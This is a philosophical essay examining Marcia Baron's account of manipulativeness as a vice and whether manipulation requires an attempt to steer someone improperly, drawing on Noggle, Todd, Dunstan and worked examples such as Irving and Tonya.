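# Does manipulation require an attempt to steer someone inappropriately? Baron's account of manipulativeness and its critics

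## What it means to say that manipulation is an attempt to steer someone

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that philosophers usually distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an invented example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has given her his reasons without success, and he is unwilling to use force. He might still make her feel guilty about her preference, nag her until she gives in, or exaggerate the advantages of the choice he favours and play down its drawbacks. Each of these could reasonably be called manipulation. The full list has ten tactics, including charm, peer pressure, sulking, and getting Tonya to doubt her own judgment so that she relies on Irving's. But if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving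 does not manipulate her by making her feel guilty about it.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as the attempt to influence people by offering reasons they can think about and evaluate. Coercion narrows people's options until the only rational course left is the one the coercer intends. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) gives a case of each. Cody tells Valerie to hand over her money or die. Rick, who works for a charity, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Both want Valerie's money, but neither is trying to manipulate her. Irving's tactics fall somewhere between the two. His nagging gives Tonya no new reasons, but it still leaves her a reasonable alternative.

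Manipulation can't be defined as influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion, though, because some influence of that kind isn't manipulative. Suppose a man wears cologne on a date, hoping that his date will feel attracted to him without reflecting on why. He is neither offering her reasons nor coercing her, yet few people would say that he is manipulating her. Todd suggests that this may be because wearing cologne takes no special knowledge of the particular person, or because anyone who agrees to go on a date knows that people do such things.

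Many philosophers would say that to manipulate people is to try, in some improper way, to get them to do, think or feel something. Marcia Baron's *Manipulativeness* (2003) applies this idea to a vice of excess in seeking to influence others, and in 2014 she gave a version about single acts. The idea combines two conditions. The attempt condition is that an influencer manipulates a target only if the influencer aims, consciously or not, to steer the target, that is, to get the target to do, think or feel a particular thing. The inappropriateness condition is that the steering must also be improper in its means, its extent or the attitude behind it. Rick tries to steer Valerie but does nothing improper, so he meets only the attempt condition. An offhand remark of Irving's might leave Tonya with the same groundless guilt that a guilt trip would have produced, and she might drop her plan because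 of it. If Irving was not aiming at either effect, even unconsciously, the attempt condition implies that he has not manipulated her.

Even if manipulation requires both conditions, meeting them may not be enough. Joel Rudinow, whose 1978 paper is one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation, imagined a man at a fork in the road who knowingly sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. The man has an aim and uses improper means, yet both Rudinow and Todd deny that this is manipulation. Rudinow's reason is that the man exploits the travellers' existing goal without trying to change it. Todd is not convinced by that explanation, because the man could instead invent an accident on the Pinsk road to persuade them to go to Minsk. They would then have a new goal, but on learning the truth they would probably feel duped rather than manipulated.

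### Acts, characters and influences

The word "manipulative" can describe something a person does, the sort of person someone is, or an influence on someone, whatever its source. Baron's 2003 address is about manipulativeness, the character trait of being disposed to manipulate, and she sets manipulation itself aside. The two are easy to confuse. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) suspects that philosophers understand manipulation in heavily moral terms partly because they regard manipulativeness as a bad trait. If he is right, the inappropriateness condition may appeal to them partly for the same reason.

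A case of Todd's shows how the answers can differ. Some neuroscientists have secretly put a chip in a man's brain, and they use it to give him various desires as an experiment in behavioural control. They are manipulating him, but it would be odd to call them manipulative people, since they may be straightforward with their friends and families. We can extend Todd's case by supposing that the chip develops a fault and produces the same desires with nobody controlling it. The influence on the man would be the same, but no one would be performing any act.

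It is unclear how much this proves. Todd compares the neuroscientists to an engineer manipulating the controls of a machine, and that sense of the word may not fit Irving. A more ordinary case at least supports the distinction between act and character. If Irving has been frank with people all his life and guilt-trips Tonya once, he has manipulated her without being a manipulative person. So a theory of the vice could be entirely correct and still leave open whether every manipulative act has an aim.

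### Trying and succeeding

Rudinow defines attempted manipulation. He began by proposing that people attempt to manipulate someone if and only if they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a weakness that is meant to leave the target unable to resist, so he dropped pressure as a separate item. Because the weakness need only be supposed, Irving can attempt to manipulate Tonya through guilt even if he is wrong to think she is prone to it.

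This definition does not support the attempt condition. Anyone who attempts to manipulate is of course attempting something, but the attempt condition is the stronger claim that nobody can manipulate without attempting to steer. Whether that is true depends on whether "manipulate" is a verb like "wake" or a verb like "lie", since people can wake a neighbour by accident but cannot lie by accident.

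Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that manipulation, like lying, depends on intention. An action is manipulation, he writes, "if and only if the relevant intention is present", and that intention is to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the influencer takes to be the ideals for those states. A liar who happens to say something true has still lied, and an influencer who is mistaken about what would be ideal for the target can likewise still act manipulatively. One of Noggle's reasons is practical. If the definition did not follow the influencer's own view, people would often manipulate without knowing it, and there is little sense in forbidding conduct that people cannot recognise as they engage in it. This is a reason to want such a concept as a guide to one's own behaviour. It is a weaker reason to think that the ordinary concept is like that, because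 targets also use the word to complain about what happened to them.

An attempt can fail. In one of Noggle's examples, Satan tempts the fasting Christ with the thought that he could turn stones into bread. Christ does not give in, but Noggle still counts the temptation as a manipulative action. Saying that one person has manipulated another normally also implies that the tactic worked. Susser and co-authors, who hold that manipulation is hidden influence, use this distinction to discuss people who often tempt or seduce others openly. In their view, such people may deserve to be called manipulative because they keep trying, but they have succeeded in manipulating someone only when that person is unaware of what they are doing.

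An attempt to steer someone can also succeed in more than one way, as shown by another of Rudinow's cases, which Noggle (2021) retells in *Manipulation in Politics*. Smith asks the admitting officer at a psychiatric clinic for a bed and is refused. He tells the officer that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with a police escort, the police recommend a night's observation, and the clinic admits him. Smith influences the police by making them believe that he might kill himself. The admitting officer doesn't share this false belief, because he heard the plan in advance, but he gives in because the situation leaves him no other workable choice. Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated them all. In 1996 Noggle had hesitated over cases where someone changes the target's circumstances rather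 than their mind. He preferred to call that "maneuvering", and compared it to herding cattle as opposed to riding a horse. By 2021 he was willing to say that "manipulation" seems apt for both. This disagreement doesn't affect the attempt condition, since Smith is trying to steer both the police and the officer.

### From conscious purpose to no purpose at all

Jongepier and Klenk (2022) observe in *Online manipulation* that writers on manipulation almost always portray it as requiring intention of some sort. Even those who define it by its effect on reason tend to include an intention. On the view that Gorin describes as dominant, for example, the influencer *intentionally* bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. But "intention of some sort" could mean several things. Lawyers call the state of mind that an offence requires its mental element, or *mens rea*, and we can likewise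 ask which state of mind manipulation requires.

Irving can illustrate most of the scale:

- He acts with conscious purpose if he decides to make Tonya feel guilty so that she will change her plans.
- He acts from an unconscious motive if he sulks in order to bring her round, and would sincerely deny, even to himself, that this is why he is sulking.
- He is reckless if he realises that his talk of everything that could go wrong may well frighten her out of all proportion, and carries on regardless.
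- He is negligent if he talks in the same way and never stops to ask what it is doing to her, though he ought to.
- At the far end there is no state of mind at all, as when a piece of software tries out different notifications on its users and keeps whichever ones bring them back most often.

In the reckless and negligent versions, Irving still wants Tonya to do as he prefers, but he is careless about how he gets her to do it. An influencer can therefore intend to steer someone without intending whatever makes the steering improper. Someone who fully accepts the attempt condition can hold that carelessness about the means is enough to make the attempt manipulative, or can insist, with Noggle, that the influencer must mean to lead the target astray. The software is a harder case for both views, though not for those who define manipulation by the kind of influence alone.

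### Why look at the manipulator?

Most definitions start from the kind of influence involved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them into three rough families. In the first, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, this fits subliminal messages, at least as people imagine them to work, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya keeps deliberating through all of them. If it means only that the influence is non-rational, it covers the cologne but also graphic warnings about smoking. Some writers instead require the influence to be hidden, but nagging is not hidden. The second family treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an excessive fear or an undeserved sense of guilt. This fits exaggeration and guilt trips better than it fits nagging and emotional blackmail, which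 involve no obvious trick. The third family treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and nagging and emotional blackmail are its natural examples. However, Iago does not use pressure when he feeds Othello's jealousy with insinuations, and most writers who describe manipulation as pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

One could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Rudinow's definition more or less does this, and it covers many more tactics than trickery or pressure would alone. But it doesn't explain why two such different things should both count as manipulation. That makes it attractive to look for the common element in the person who uses the tactics, perhaps in a vice, an intention, or a lack of care.

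Noggle also argues for focusing on the influencer because the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and harmless in another. The students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner are supposed to have conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door, whereas a therapist may use conditioning to give patients desires that fit what they believe they have reason to do. A speaker may describe starving children vividly so that listeners give the children's suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves, and this does not look like manipulation even though it works through feeling. Noggle concludes that we cannot distinguish such cases by listing manipulative techniques, so the difference must lie in the influencer's intention. This argument is convincing against a bare list, but a trickery theorist can reply that the results also differ,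 since the therapist's patients end up with desires that fit their beliefs and Skinner did not. We can describe that difference without mentioning anyone's intentions.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

Whether an influence is manipulation is a separate question from when and why manipulation is wrong, though the inappropriateness condition makes the two easy to confuse. Suppose that Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator, plays on her emotions until she reveals where it is. Irving seems to have manipulated her, and he also seems justified in doing so. Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. A more common view is that there is at least a presumption against it, which special circumstances can cancel or more important considerations can outweigh.

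Allen Wood goes further and argues that the definition of manipulation should contain no moral judgment. As Jongepier and Klenk present his argument, people cite manipulation to explain what is wrong with something, such as social media, and the explanation would lose some of its force if "manipulative" already meant "bad". Wood also gives the example of a politician we might well applaud for silencing a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security remove him. This example does not refute the inappropriateness condition, because a means can be improper in itself and still be the best one available. But if the politician manipulated the heckler and was right to do so, "improper" in that condition cannot mean wrong all things considered.

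## Baron's account of manipulativeness as a vice

Baron delivered "Manipulativeness" in 2003 as her presidential address to the Central Division of the American Philosophical Association. She assumes that being manipulative is a vice and asks what makes it one. She also takes seriously the claim that people can go too far in the opposite direction, so she has to ask how much influence a decent person should try to have. She uses Aristotle's model of virtue to address both questions.

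Jongepier and Klenk cite Baron's address for the suggestion that manipulation is "too varied" to have core cases. If so, a study of single acts may find nothing that they all share, which is a reason to begin with the trait of manipulativeness instead. Someone's character might explain why the same person flatters one friend and sulks at another.

### Virtue as a mean

Aristotle observed that excess and deficiency can both ruin health and strength, as when an athlete trains too much or too little. He thought character works the same way. Courage lies between fearing too much, as cowards do, and fearing too little, as rash people do.

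This mean depends on the situation and is not a halfway point. A courageous soldier fears the right things, at the right time, in the right way and for the right reasons, and so may be right to charge one day and retreat the next. Aristotle did not think rules could settle this in advance. He compared ethical judgment to medicine and navigation, in which practitioners have to consider each particular case.

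On this view a virtue or a vice is a condition that a person is in, which Aristotle calls a *hexis*. Translators often render the word as "habit", but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* rejects that translation. A *hexis* is a settled state of character, which shows in what people notice and want as well as in what they do, so a single action is weak evidence of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* points out that someone can lack a virtue without having a vice, and gives continence and incontinence as examples of conditions in between. Continent people are tempted to act badly but resist, whereas incontinent people know better and give in.

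### Too much influence and too little

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Baron suggests that manipulativeness is a vice of excess. The vice concerns how much people seek to influence the conduct of others, and also "how and when and to whom and for what sorts of ends" they do so. Someone can go wrong in one of these respects but not the others.

Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, gives an example in which a manipulator's end, method and choice of target are all bad. Sarah is trying to cut down on her drinking. Her friend Percy finds her less fun sober, so he buys her drinks on their next night out and accuses her of ingratitude when she tries to decline. She ends up drunk. Percy's end is poor because he cares more about his own entertainment than about Sarah's plan. His method is bad because he makes her feel that refusing a drink insults him.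 He has also chosen someone particularly likely to suffer from it.

People with good ends can also go to excess. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the heroine of the French film *Amélie*, who secretly sets out to make the people around her happy. She engineers a love affair and convinces a widow that her husband, who had abandoned her before his accidental death, had wanted to come back. Amélie gains nothing from this and the results are mostly pleasant, but the paper calls her a meddler and her behaviour creepy. She barely knows these people and has no grounds for presuming that they would welcome her actions. Friends who organise a surprise party also act in secret, but they may have good grounds for that presumption. In Baron's terms, we could say that Amélie has kind ends but goes wrong in whom she seeks to influence and how.

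Applying the account here requires extending it slightly. The words the encyclopedia quotes are about influencing people's conduct, whereas Amélie mostly wants to change what people believe and feel. There seems to be no good reason to exclude influence of that kind. A man who constantly worked on his wife's feelings would be manipulative even if he never wanted her to do anything in particular.

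Aristotle used the word "excess" broadly enough to cover faults of method as well as amount. He said that people can be excessive in their anger by being angry with the wrong person or for too long, as well as by being too angry. Similarly, Percy can be excessive by seeking influence in a way that he shouldn't, even if he does it only once a year and so doesn't seek a great deal of influence.

At the opposite extreme from manipulativeness, Baron places "the vice of refraining from offering potentially helpful counsel" and the failure to try to stop someone from doing something very dangerous. Her example of the latter is letting a drunk guest drive home. The host may think he is respecting his guest's freedom, but he could have asked for the car keys or offered a bed for the night.

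Both failings consist in making no attempt to influence the other person. Neither is a failure to manipulate, since someone can give advice openly and the host can openly ask for the keys. The scale therefore measures how people seek influence in general, with manipulativeness somewhere near the top, and this later creates a problem for the account.

Baron also asks what virtue corresponds to the vice. Her description of the excess suggests that people with this virtue get the extent, manner, timing, recipients and ends of their influence right. English has no obvious name for it. "Tact" describes a good manner but not the willingness to take a drunk man's keys, and "restraint" describes only the avoidance of excess. The right amount of influence varies with the situation. A host with this virtue might say nothing about her guest's taste in wine, mention once that his new business looks risky,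 and then do everything she can to stop him from driving drunk.

### Manipulativeness that people admire

Baron examines both egregious cases of manipulativeness and forms that some people see as virtuous. Her examples include more than deceit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among writers who discuss forms of manipulation best understood as pressure.

The philosopher Patricia Greenspan notes that popular books often commend manipulation as a skill in managing people. Her example of manipulation that might be benign is the scene in which Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence. He feigns enthusiasm for the job, and his friends end up doing it for him. They give him small items for the privilege, which he later trades for coupons that earn him a Sunday School award. No harm is done, and some people might dismiss any complaint about what he did.

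Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is not even typically bad, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thinks that calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly is manipulation, and that human relations depend on a good deal of this.

Baron's model can accommodate some of this. People who put a nervous guest at ease may be seeking the right amount of influence in the right way, and if so, their behavior is no sign of a vice, whatever we call it. Tom is a harder case. Each of his friends goes home happy, and it would be harsh to condemn a boy for one clever trick. But suppose he grows up to be a manager who treats all his staff this way. They would learn that his enthusiasm for a task is no evidence that it is worth doing, and they would be right to think less of him. A disposition can be bad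 even if most of the acts it produces do no damage. This is one advantage of studying the trait, since someone who looked at Tom's tricks one at a time might never find a serious objection.

### From the vice to the attempt

Baron's address is about character, and the attempt condition is about acts. Still, her description of the vice suggests an argument for the attempt condition. The following version is a reconstruction, and its first part concerns only the trait:

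1. Manipulativeness is a disposition to go to excess in seeking to influence others.
2. To seek to influence people is to attempt to influence them.
3. So whatever has no disposition to attempt to influence anyone cannot be manipulative.

The conclusion has to mention a disposition because people keep their vices when they have no opportunity to exercise them. A manipulative man stranded alone on an island doesn't try to influence anyone, but he is still manipulative and will probably start again once he is rescued.

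The claim that seeking is attempting looks close to a truism, but it does exclude influencing people without aiming to. Dunstan describes a handsome man whose looks make passers-by envious or attracted to him as he walks down the street. He might affect people this way every day, and far more of them than Percy will ever meet, without being at all manipulative.

The argument also does not imply that manipulative people know what they are doing. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* says that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that intentional behaviour need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person engaged in it. People can seek influence in the same way, as Irving did when he sulked from an unconscious motive.

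The most substantial premise is that manipulativeness is an excess in *seeking* influence, as opposed to having it. Some bad traits, such as greed, depend on what a person wants. Repeatedly inheriting money by luck does not make someone greedy. But a man can be intimidating because of his size and loud voice, even if he has no wish to frighten anybody. A critic could say that manipulativeness is likewise a matter of one's effect on other people.

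I think ordinary judgments mostly favour the comparison with greed.

Suppose that Tonya's aunt falls ill whenever her relatives plan a holiday without her, and that they always cancel. They may well call her manipulative. If they then learn that she has a real condition brought on by stress, and that she has always wanted them to go, they will take it back. They still cancel their holidays when she falls ill, but they no longer think she was trying to make them stay.

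To get from the trait to the act, the argument needs another premise:

4. Every act of manipulation manifests manipulativeness.
5. So every act of manipulation is an attempt to influence someone.

Todd comes close to endorsing the added premise, but only for what he calls "interpersonal manipulation," meaning cases in which it is appropriate to say that the manipulators are *being manipulative*. He describes this as manifesting the vice of having a manipulative personality. He treats his neuroscientists as an exception, so even if he is right about interpersonal manipulation, the argument would not cover every act we call manipulation.

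### A considerate person's single lapse

Ordinary acts between friends also pose a problem for the added premise. Suppose Irving has always left Tonya to make her own decisions. She now plans to take a job abroad. He believes the choice is hers and that it would be wrong to interfere, but one evening, tired and afraid of losing her, he reminds her of everything he has given up for her and asks how she can leave him now. She turns the job down. He is ashamed the next morning and never does anything like it again.

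Irving acted against his own better judgment, so this manipulation comes from incontinence and not from the vice. Cases like his may be fairly common. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says that manipulation thrives in close relationships, even among people who otherwise avoid conduct such as coercion.

Narrowing the trait, so that Irving is manipulative only towards Tonya, doesn't save the premise. A man can be straightforward at work and manipulative at home, and it is reasonable to say so if he has behaved badly towards his wife for twenty years, but not if he has done so on one evening.

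A better repair draws on Aristotle, who thought that we call an act "just" if it is the sort of act a just person would do, even if the person doing it is not just. We could likewise say that an act is manipulation only if it is the sort of act that manipulative people characteristically do. Irving's speech to Tonya easily meets this condition.

But this repair does not establish the attempt condition, because we still have to say what makes two acts the same sort of act. If using the same words and producing the same groundless guilt is enough, an offhand remark could qualify even though the speaker was not aiming at anything. We could exclude the remark by requiring that acts of the relevant sort include an attempt to influence someone, but that would assume what the argument was meant to prove.

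We could instead say that a manipulative act shows, on one occasion, the fault that manipulative people show regularly. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* makes this kind of proposal directly about acts, suggesting that when we call them manipulative, we may be picking out attempts to influence or control people that somehow go too far. This covers Irving's lapse and implies that manipulation requires an attempt. However, it more or less combines the attempt condition with the inappropriateness condition. Anyone who doubts that manipulation requires an attempt will doubt this proposal for the same reason, and facts about Irving's character won't help persuade them.

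The vice might still offer some indirect support for the view that a manipulative act requires an aim. It would be neat if "manipulative" had related meanings for people and for acts, as many words for character do. A generous act by a stingy person is still an act of giving, with the aim that generous people usually have. But not all character words follow this pattern, since a tactful person can make a tactless remark without aiming at anything. The aunt's case gives some reason to group "manipulative" with "generous" when it describes people, but less reason when it describes a single act, because her relatives might still wonder what to call her influence on them.

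### Manipulating the drunk guest

Baron's example of the drunk guest raises a different problem for the idea that a manipulative act always shows an excess. Suppose the host asks the guest for his keys and he refuses. The host knows he is terrified of losing his driving licence. She talks about police patrols until he is far more frightened of them than the quiet road home warrants, and he agrees to stay the night.

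This looks like manipulation, since the host inflames a fear to change the guest's mind. It also looks like what a good host might do once a polite request has failed. She is trying to influence the right person, at the right time and for an excellent reason. If no gentler method would have worked, it is hard to say she has sought too much influence.

Jongepier and Klenk cite Baron's address for the view that manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, which means that there is always a reason against it, but other considerations, such as good consequences, can outweigh that reason. This would explain why the host should regret having to play on her guest's fear, but it does not fit easily with the claim that every manipulative act is excessive. On Aristotle's model, the mean depends on the circumstances, and an act that is right in the circumstances hits the mean. So if a virtuous person would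 do what the host did, the host did not seek influence to excess.

A defender of the claim would need some standard other than the mean to say that only the method is excessive and that the guest's safety makes up for it, because this judges the method apart from the circumstances. It would also be strange to deny that the host manipulates her guest, since she would have been manipulating him if she had done exactly the same to get him to stay for another round of cards.

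The example is consistent with the attempt condition, because the host is plainly trying to get her guest to stay. But it threatens the requirement that the steering be inappropriate, at least if we explain impropriety as an excess in Aristotle's sense.

### Is the account too wide?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general worry about using Baron's account to say what manipulation is, which is that there are other ways of going wrong about how to influence people. The approach might seem promising because a shared vice could be what unites trickery and pressure.

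Coercion is an obvious example of influence that can be excessive without being manipulative. When Cody threatens Valerie, he goes to excess in how and why he tries to influence her, but he is not manipulating her. In a case of Dunstan's, a father, Jonathon, wants his son Timmy to go to bed. He first tells Timmy that he will be tired at school the next day. When that fails, he promises him ice cream for breakfast, which he does not intend to provide. Finally, he threatens to ban Timmy from watching television for a week. Dunstan describes these as persuasion, manipulation and coercion, respectively. Jonathon has the same aim throughout, and he may become more determined as the evening goes on, but how excessive he is would not explain why the false promise is manipulation and the threat is not.

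The encyclopedia's other counterexample is someone who argues too much. Suppose Tonya has decided to sell her house. She has every right to do so, and she has told Irving she doesn't want to discuss it further. Every morning he still sends her a new, sound argument against the sale. Irving is being a nuisance and seeking more influence over Tonya than he should, but he does not seem to be manipulating her.

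One could reply that enough arguments amount to nagging, which many people count as manipulation. Tonya might give in simply to make the messages stop. The encyclopedia mentions Michael Cholbi's related suggestion that manipulation may work by wearing down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. If Irving is relying on something like this, he may well be manipulating Tonya. But he might be relying only on the quality of his arguments, and might even be horrified to learn that she had given in from exhaustion. In that version he still goes to excess but isn't manipulating her, so the counterexample seems to succeed.

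### Does it help that Baron is describing a trait?

A defender of Baron could reply that she is not trying to define manipulation. She can explain what is wrong with manipulative people without giving a test that separates Jonathon's false promise from his threat, just as someone can explain why cowardice is a vice without giving a test for whether a particular soldier has fled or withdrawn.

This is a fair reply to anyone who criticises the address for failing to define the act of manipulation. But it does not answer the counterexamples, because we can turn them into examples of character. Imagine a man who rules his family through open threats, and a woman who cannot let any disagreement go until she has won the argument. Both are disposed to go to excess in trying to influence others. We would call him a bully and her overbearing, but we would not call either manipulative. Someone who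 had suffered from both a bully and a manipulator might even say that the bully was at least honest about what he wanted. Excess in seeking influence is therefore too broad to define either the trait or the act.

The best response is probably that manipulativeness is only one of the vices of excess. Baron asks what "vice or vices" lie in the opposite direction, which leaves room for more than one way of seeking too little influence. There could equally be more than one way of seeking too much, and bullying could be another. On this reading, Baron has told us that manipulativeness is a vice of excess, but we still need to know what distinguishes it from the others.

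The most obvious way to distinguish manipulativeness from bullying is by the kind of influence involved. Bullies threaten people, whereas manipulative people trick them or put less open kinds of pressure on them. But if we identify the vice this way, we need to know which kinds of influence are manipulative before we can say what manipulativeness is, so we can't then explain manipulation as whatever comes from that vice. Another option is to look at the manipulator's attitude to the target, which Baron takes up in her 2014 analysis of the act. The encyclopedia suggests combining some of her insights about the manipulator's mindset with a more specific description of the influence it leads to. That seems sensible, but it gives up the hope that the vice alone could explain what trickery and pressure have in common beyond the excess they share with coercion.

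The bully and the overbearing woman don't refute the argument from vice to attempt. They show that seeking too much influence is not enough to make someone manipulative, but the argument requires only that it be necessary. We can rewrite the first premise to say that manipulativeness is *one kind* of disposition to go to excess in seeking influence, and the conclusion about the trait still follows. Both people are also trying very hard to influence others, so they can't show that manipulativeness requires no trying. To show that, a critic would have to find a manipulative person who isn't trying, even unconsciously, to get anyone to do, think or feel anything.

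## What the manipulator must intend

In her 2014 chapter, "The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation", Baron turns from manipulativeness as a trait to manipulation as an act. She asks what state of mind people must be in for their influence on someone else to count as manipulation, a question modeled on one in criminal law.

Most serious offences have a mental element, as CILEx Law School's *Fundamental Principles of Criminal Liability 2* (2019) explains. This element varies with the offence, so *Mens rea*, a chapter from another criminal law textbook, tells students to look for it in the definition of each crime. In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, whereas recklessness is enough for criminal damage.

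An offence can also require different states of mind about different things. Suppose a man selling a car tells the buyer that it has never been in a crash. He has no idea whether this is true, and it turns out to be false. To convict him under England's Fraud Act 2006, the prosecution has to show that he was dishonest and meant to gain by saying it. It also has to show that he knew the claim might be false, but not that he knew it was false.

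Baron says that the manipulator may have only "a combination of intent and recklessness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The manipulator intends to get the other person to do what the manipulator wants, and is reckless in how they go about it.

On a broader version of the second part, the manipulator has too little concern for the other person as an agent, meaning someone who makes up her own mind. This version covers negligence as well as recklessness, so it applies to Irving even if he never notices that his warnings are frightening Tonya. Michael Klenk has since built an account of manipulation on negligence. The requirement is only a minimum. In his 2015 review of the collection containing Baron's chapter, Gerald Harrison describes it as being reckless "or worse", so people who mislead others on purpose also meet it.

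Concern for people as agents differs from concern for their welfare. A mother who invents chest pains to stop her grown-up son from emigrating may be thinking only of his happiness, but she is not treating the decision as his. Massimo Renzo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, similarly says that someone who manipulates people for their own good adopts their happiness as an end but doesn't treat them as free to choose which ends to pursue and how.

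### What Baron does not require

Manipulators don't have to think of what they intend to do as manipulation. Harrison reports that, on Baron's view, the intention can simply be to influence someone. "Manipulation" is an unflattering word, and people who guilt-trip a friend probably think they are getting through to her or standing up for themselves. Dunstan notes that someone who conditions another person may think of it as only "training". If manipulators had to see their conduct as manipulation, people with a favourable enough view of their own behaviour could never manipulate anyone, and neither could small children, who can wheedle long before they have the concept.

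Baron also doesn't think manipulators have to intend to lead anyone astray. This is her main difference from Noggle, who thinks they must. Dunstan starts from Noggle's definition but comes to think it too strict, and his reason supports Baron. He uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who know that what they say is false, and bullshitters, who don't care whether it is true. Dunstan suspects that most manipulators resemble bullshitters, because they are thinking about what they want and use whatever seems likely to get it.

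Dunstan's example is a busy waiter, John, who wants to take a customer's order and move on, so he says the vegetable soup is vegan without knowing whether it is. He later realises that it contains butter. Dunstan concludes that John manipulated the customer recklessly. This is not the most convincing example, since many people would just call John careless.

A better counterexample might be Irving, who is trying to put Tonya off a house near a river. He has heard a rumor of floods there and doesn't know whether it is true. Tonya looks worried when he mentions it, so he keeps bringing it up, adding details as they occur to him. For all he knows the danger is real, so he isn't trying to give her a false belief or a misplaced fear. But he would have said the same things if the river had dried up years ago. This looks like manipulation, yet Noggle's definition has trouble including it. Noggle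 could reply that Irving wants Tonya to be more certain than the evidence warrants, but Irving may never have thought about the evidence.

Finally, Baron holds that manipulators can be unaware of their own aim. Dunstan extends a case of Noggle's in which two friends, Hansel and Gretel, take turns choosing where to eat. Gretel chooses a restaurant that Hansel dislikes, and he huffs and complains until she asks where he would rather go. When another friend accuses him of manipulating Gretel, Hansel protests that he was only reacting to the prospect of a bad meal, but after some discussion he admits that the accusation is fair. Dunstan concludes that nobody can manipulate by accident, but that people may not fully understand their own intentions.

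Requiring manipulators to be aware of their motives would perversely imply that the better Hansel became at hiding his motives from himself, the harder it would be for him to manipulate anyone. Kate Manne's cases of hidden motive, in the same collection as Baron's chapter, raise the same issue.

Still, it is hard to call Hansel reckless. If he doesn't know that he is trying to change Gretel's mind, he can hardly have noticed a risk of changing it unfairly. He may have noticed how miserable he was making her, but if he didn't, only the broader version of Baron's second requirement applies to him. So Baron's view that manipulators can be unaware of their aim fits better with "too little concern" than with recklessness in the strict sense.

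### The same story told four ways

Different versions of one example show how the two parts of Baron's mental element work together. Tonya has booked a diving course. At dinner, Irving tells her about a friend of his who drowned while diving, and the story frightens her so much that she cancels the course. All of this happens in every version, but Irving's state of mind differs.

In one version he wants Tonya at home that week to help him move house. He knows stories about drowning terrify her. He leaves out that his friend was alone in a cave and had been drinking, and he doesn't care whether her fear is related to the risks of a supervised course. He has an aim and shows too little concern for her as an agent, so he is manipulating her.

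Now suppose he wants her to cancel because he thinks diving is dangerous. He mentions the cave and the drinking, and admits that courses for beginners are much safer. When he sees how shaken she is, he suggests that she speak to an instructor before deciding. He still wants her to cancel, and she still does, because he has frightened her more than he meant to. But he tried to persuade her and took care to let her judge for herself, so on Baron's account this isn't manipulation.

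Irving might also not care whether Tonya goes diving. Another guest asks what happened to his friend, and Irving answers at length. He can see Tonya turning pale, and he remembers the course, but he can't be bothered to change the subject or mention the cave. This is inconsiderate, and Tonya has every right to be annoyed with him. However, he isn't manipulating her, because he isn't trying to get her to do, think or feel anything.

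Or he might answer the other guest without realising that Tonya can hear. As soon as he finds out, he tells her the rest of the story, but she cancels anyway. Here he doesn't have that aim, and he isn't unconcerned either. He has influenced her by accident and has nothing to apologise for.

The attempt condition explains why Irving manipulates Tonya when he wants help with his move but not when he is merely inconsiderate. In both versions, he knows how the story affects her. If Tonya accused the inconsiderate Irving of manipulating her, he could truthfully reply that he didn't care whether she went diving. That seems a good answer to her accusation, though it wouldn't defend him against a charge of selfishness. But it works only if he is also indifferent to her feelings. If he had dragged the story out because he enjoyed watching her squirm, he would have been trying to make her feel something,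 so he couldn't say he wasn't trying to steer her.

### Tears that sway a friend

Foreseen influence is harder to judge when the person exerting it would welcome it. Suppose Irving is about to leave for a weekend in the mountains when Tonya hears that her sister is seriously ill. She starts to cry. She knows he can't bear to see her cry and will almost certainly stay, and she would be glad of the company. But she is crying because of her sister, not to keep him there.

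Under Baron's two requirements, Tonya isn't manipulating Irving because she doesn't aim to steer him. That seems right, but the law sometimes gives foresight more weight. *Mens rea* lists "oblique intent" alongside direct intent. English lawyers use the term for results that people don't seek but know to be virtually certain. In a standard example, a man blows up an aeroplane in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but a jury may find that he intended their deaths. If manipulation followed the same rule, Tonya would count as intending to make Irving stay just because she knew he would.

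Foreseeing that you will influence someone can't be enough, as a general rule, to count as steering them, because people foresee much of their influence on each other. A widow knows that her grief will affect her children and may lead them to change their plans. If knowing this were enough, she could avoid steering them only by hiding how she feels.

Yet foresight does matter elsewhere in Baron's account. To be reckless about his methods, Irving only has to foresee that his story may frighten Tonya out of all proportion, whereas foreseeing that she may cancel doesn't give him the aim of making her cancel. A comparison in Dunstan suggests a reason for this difference. He likens influence in good faith to a martial arts contest, in which the fighters try to affect each other physically but also take some care of each other. People who set out to land blows have a special responsibility for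 where the blows land. Similarly, trying to change people's minds makes us answerable for how we change them, in a way that being upset in front of them does not.

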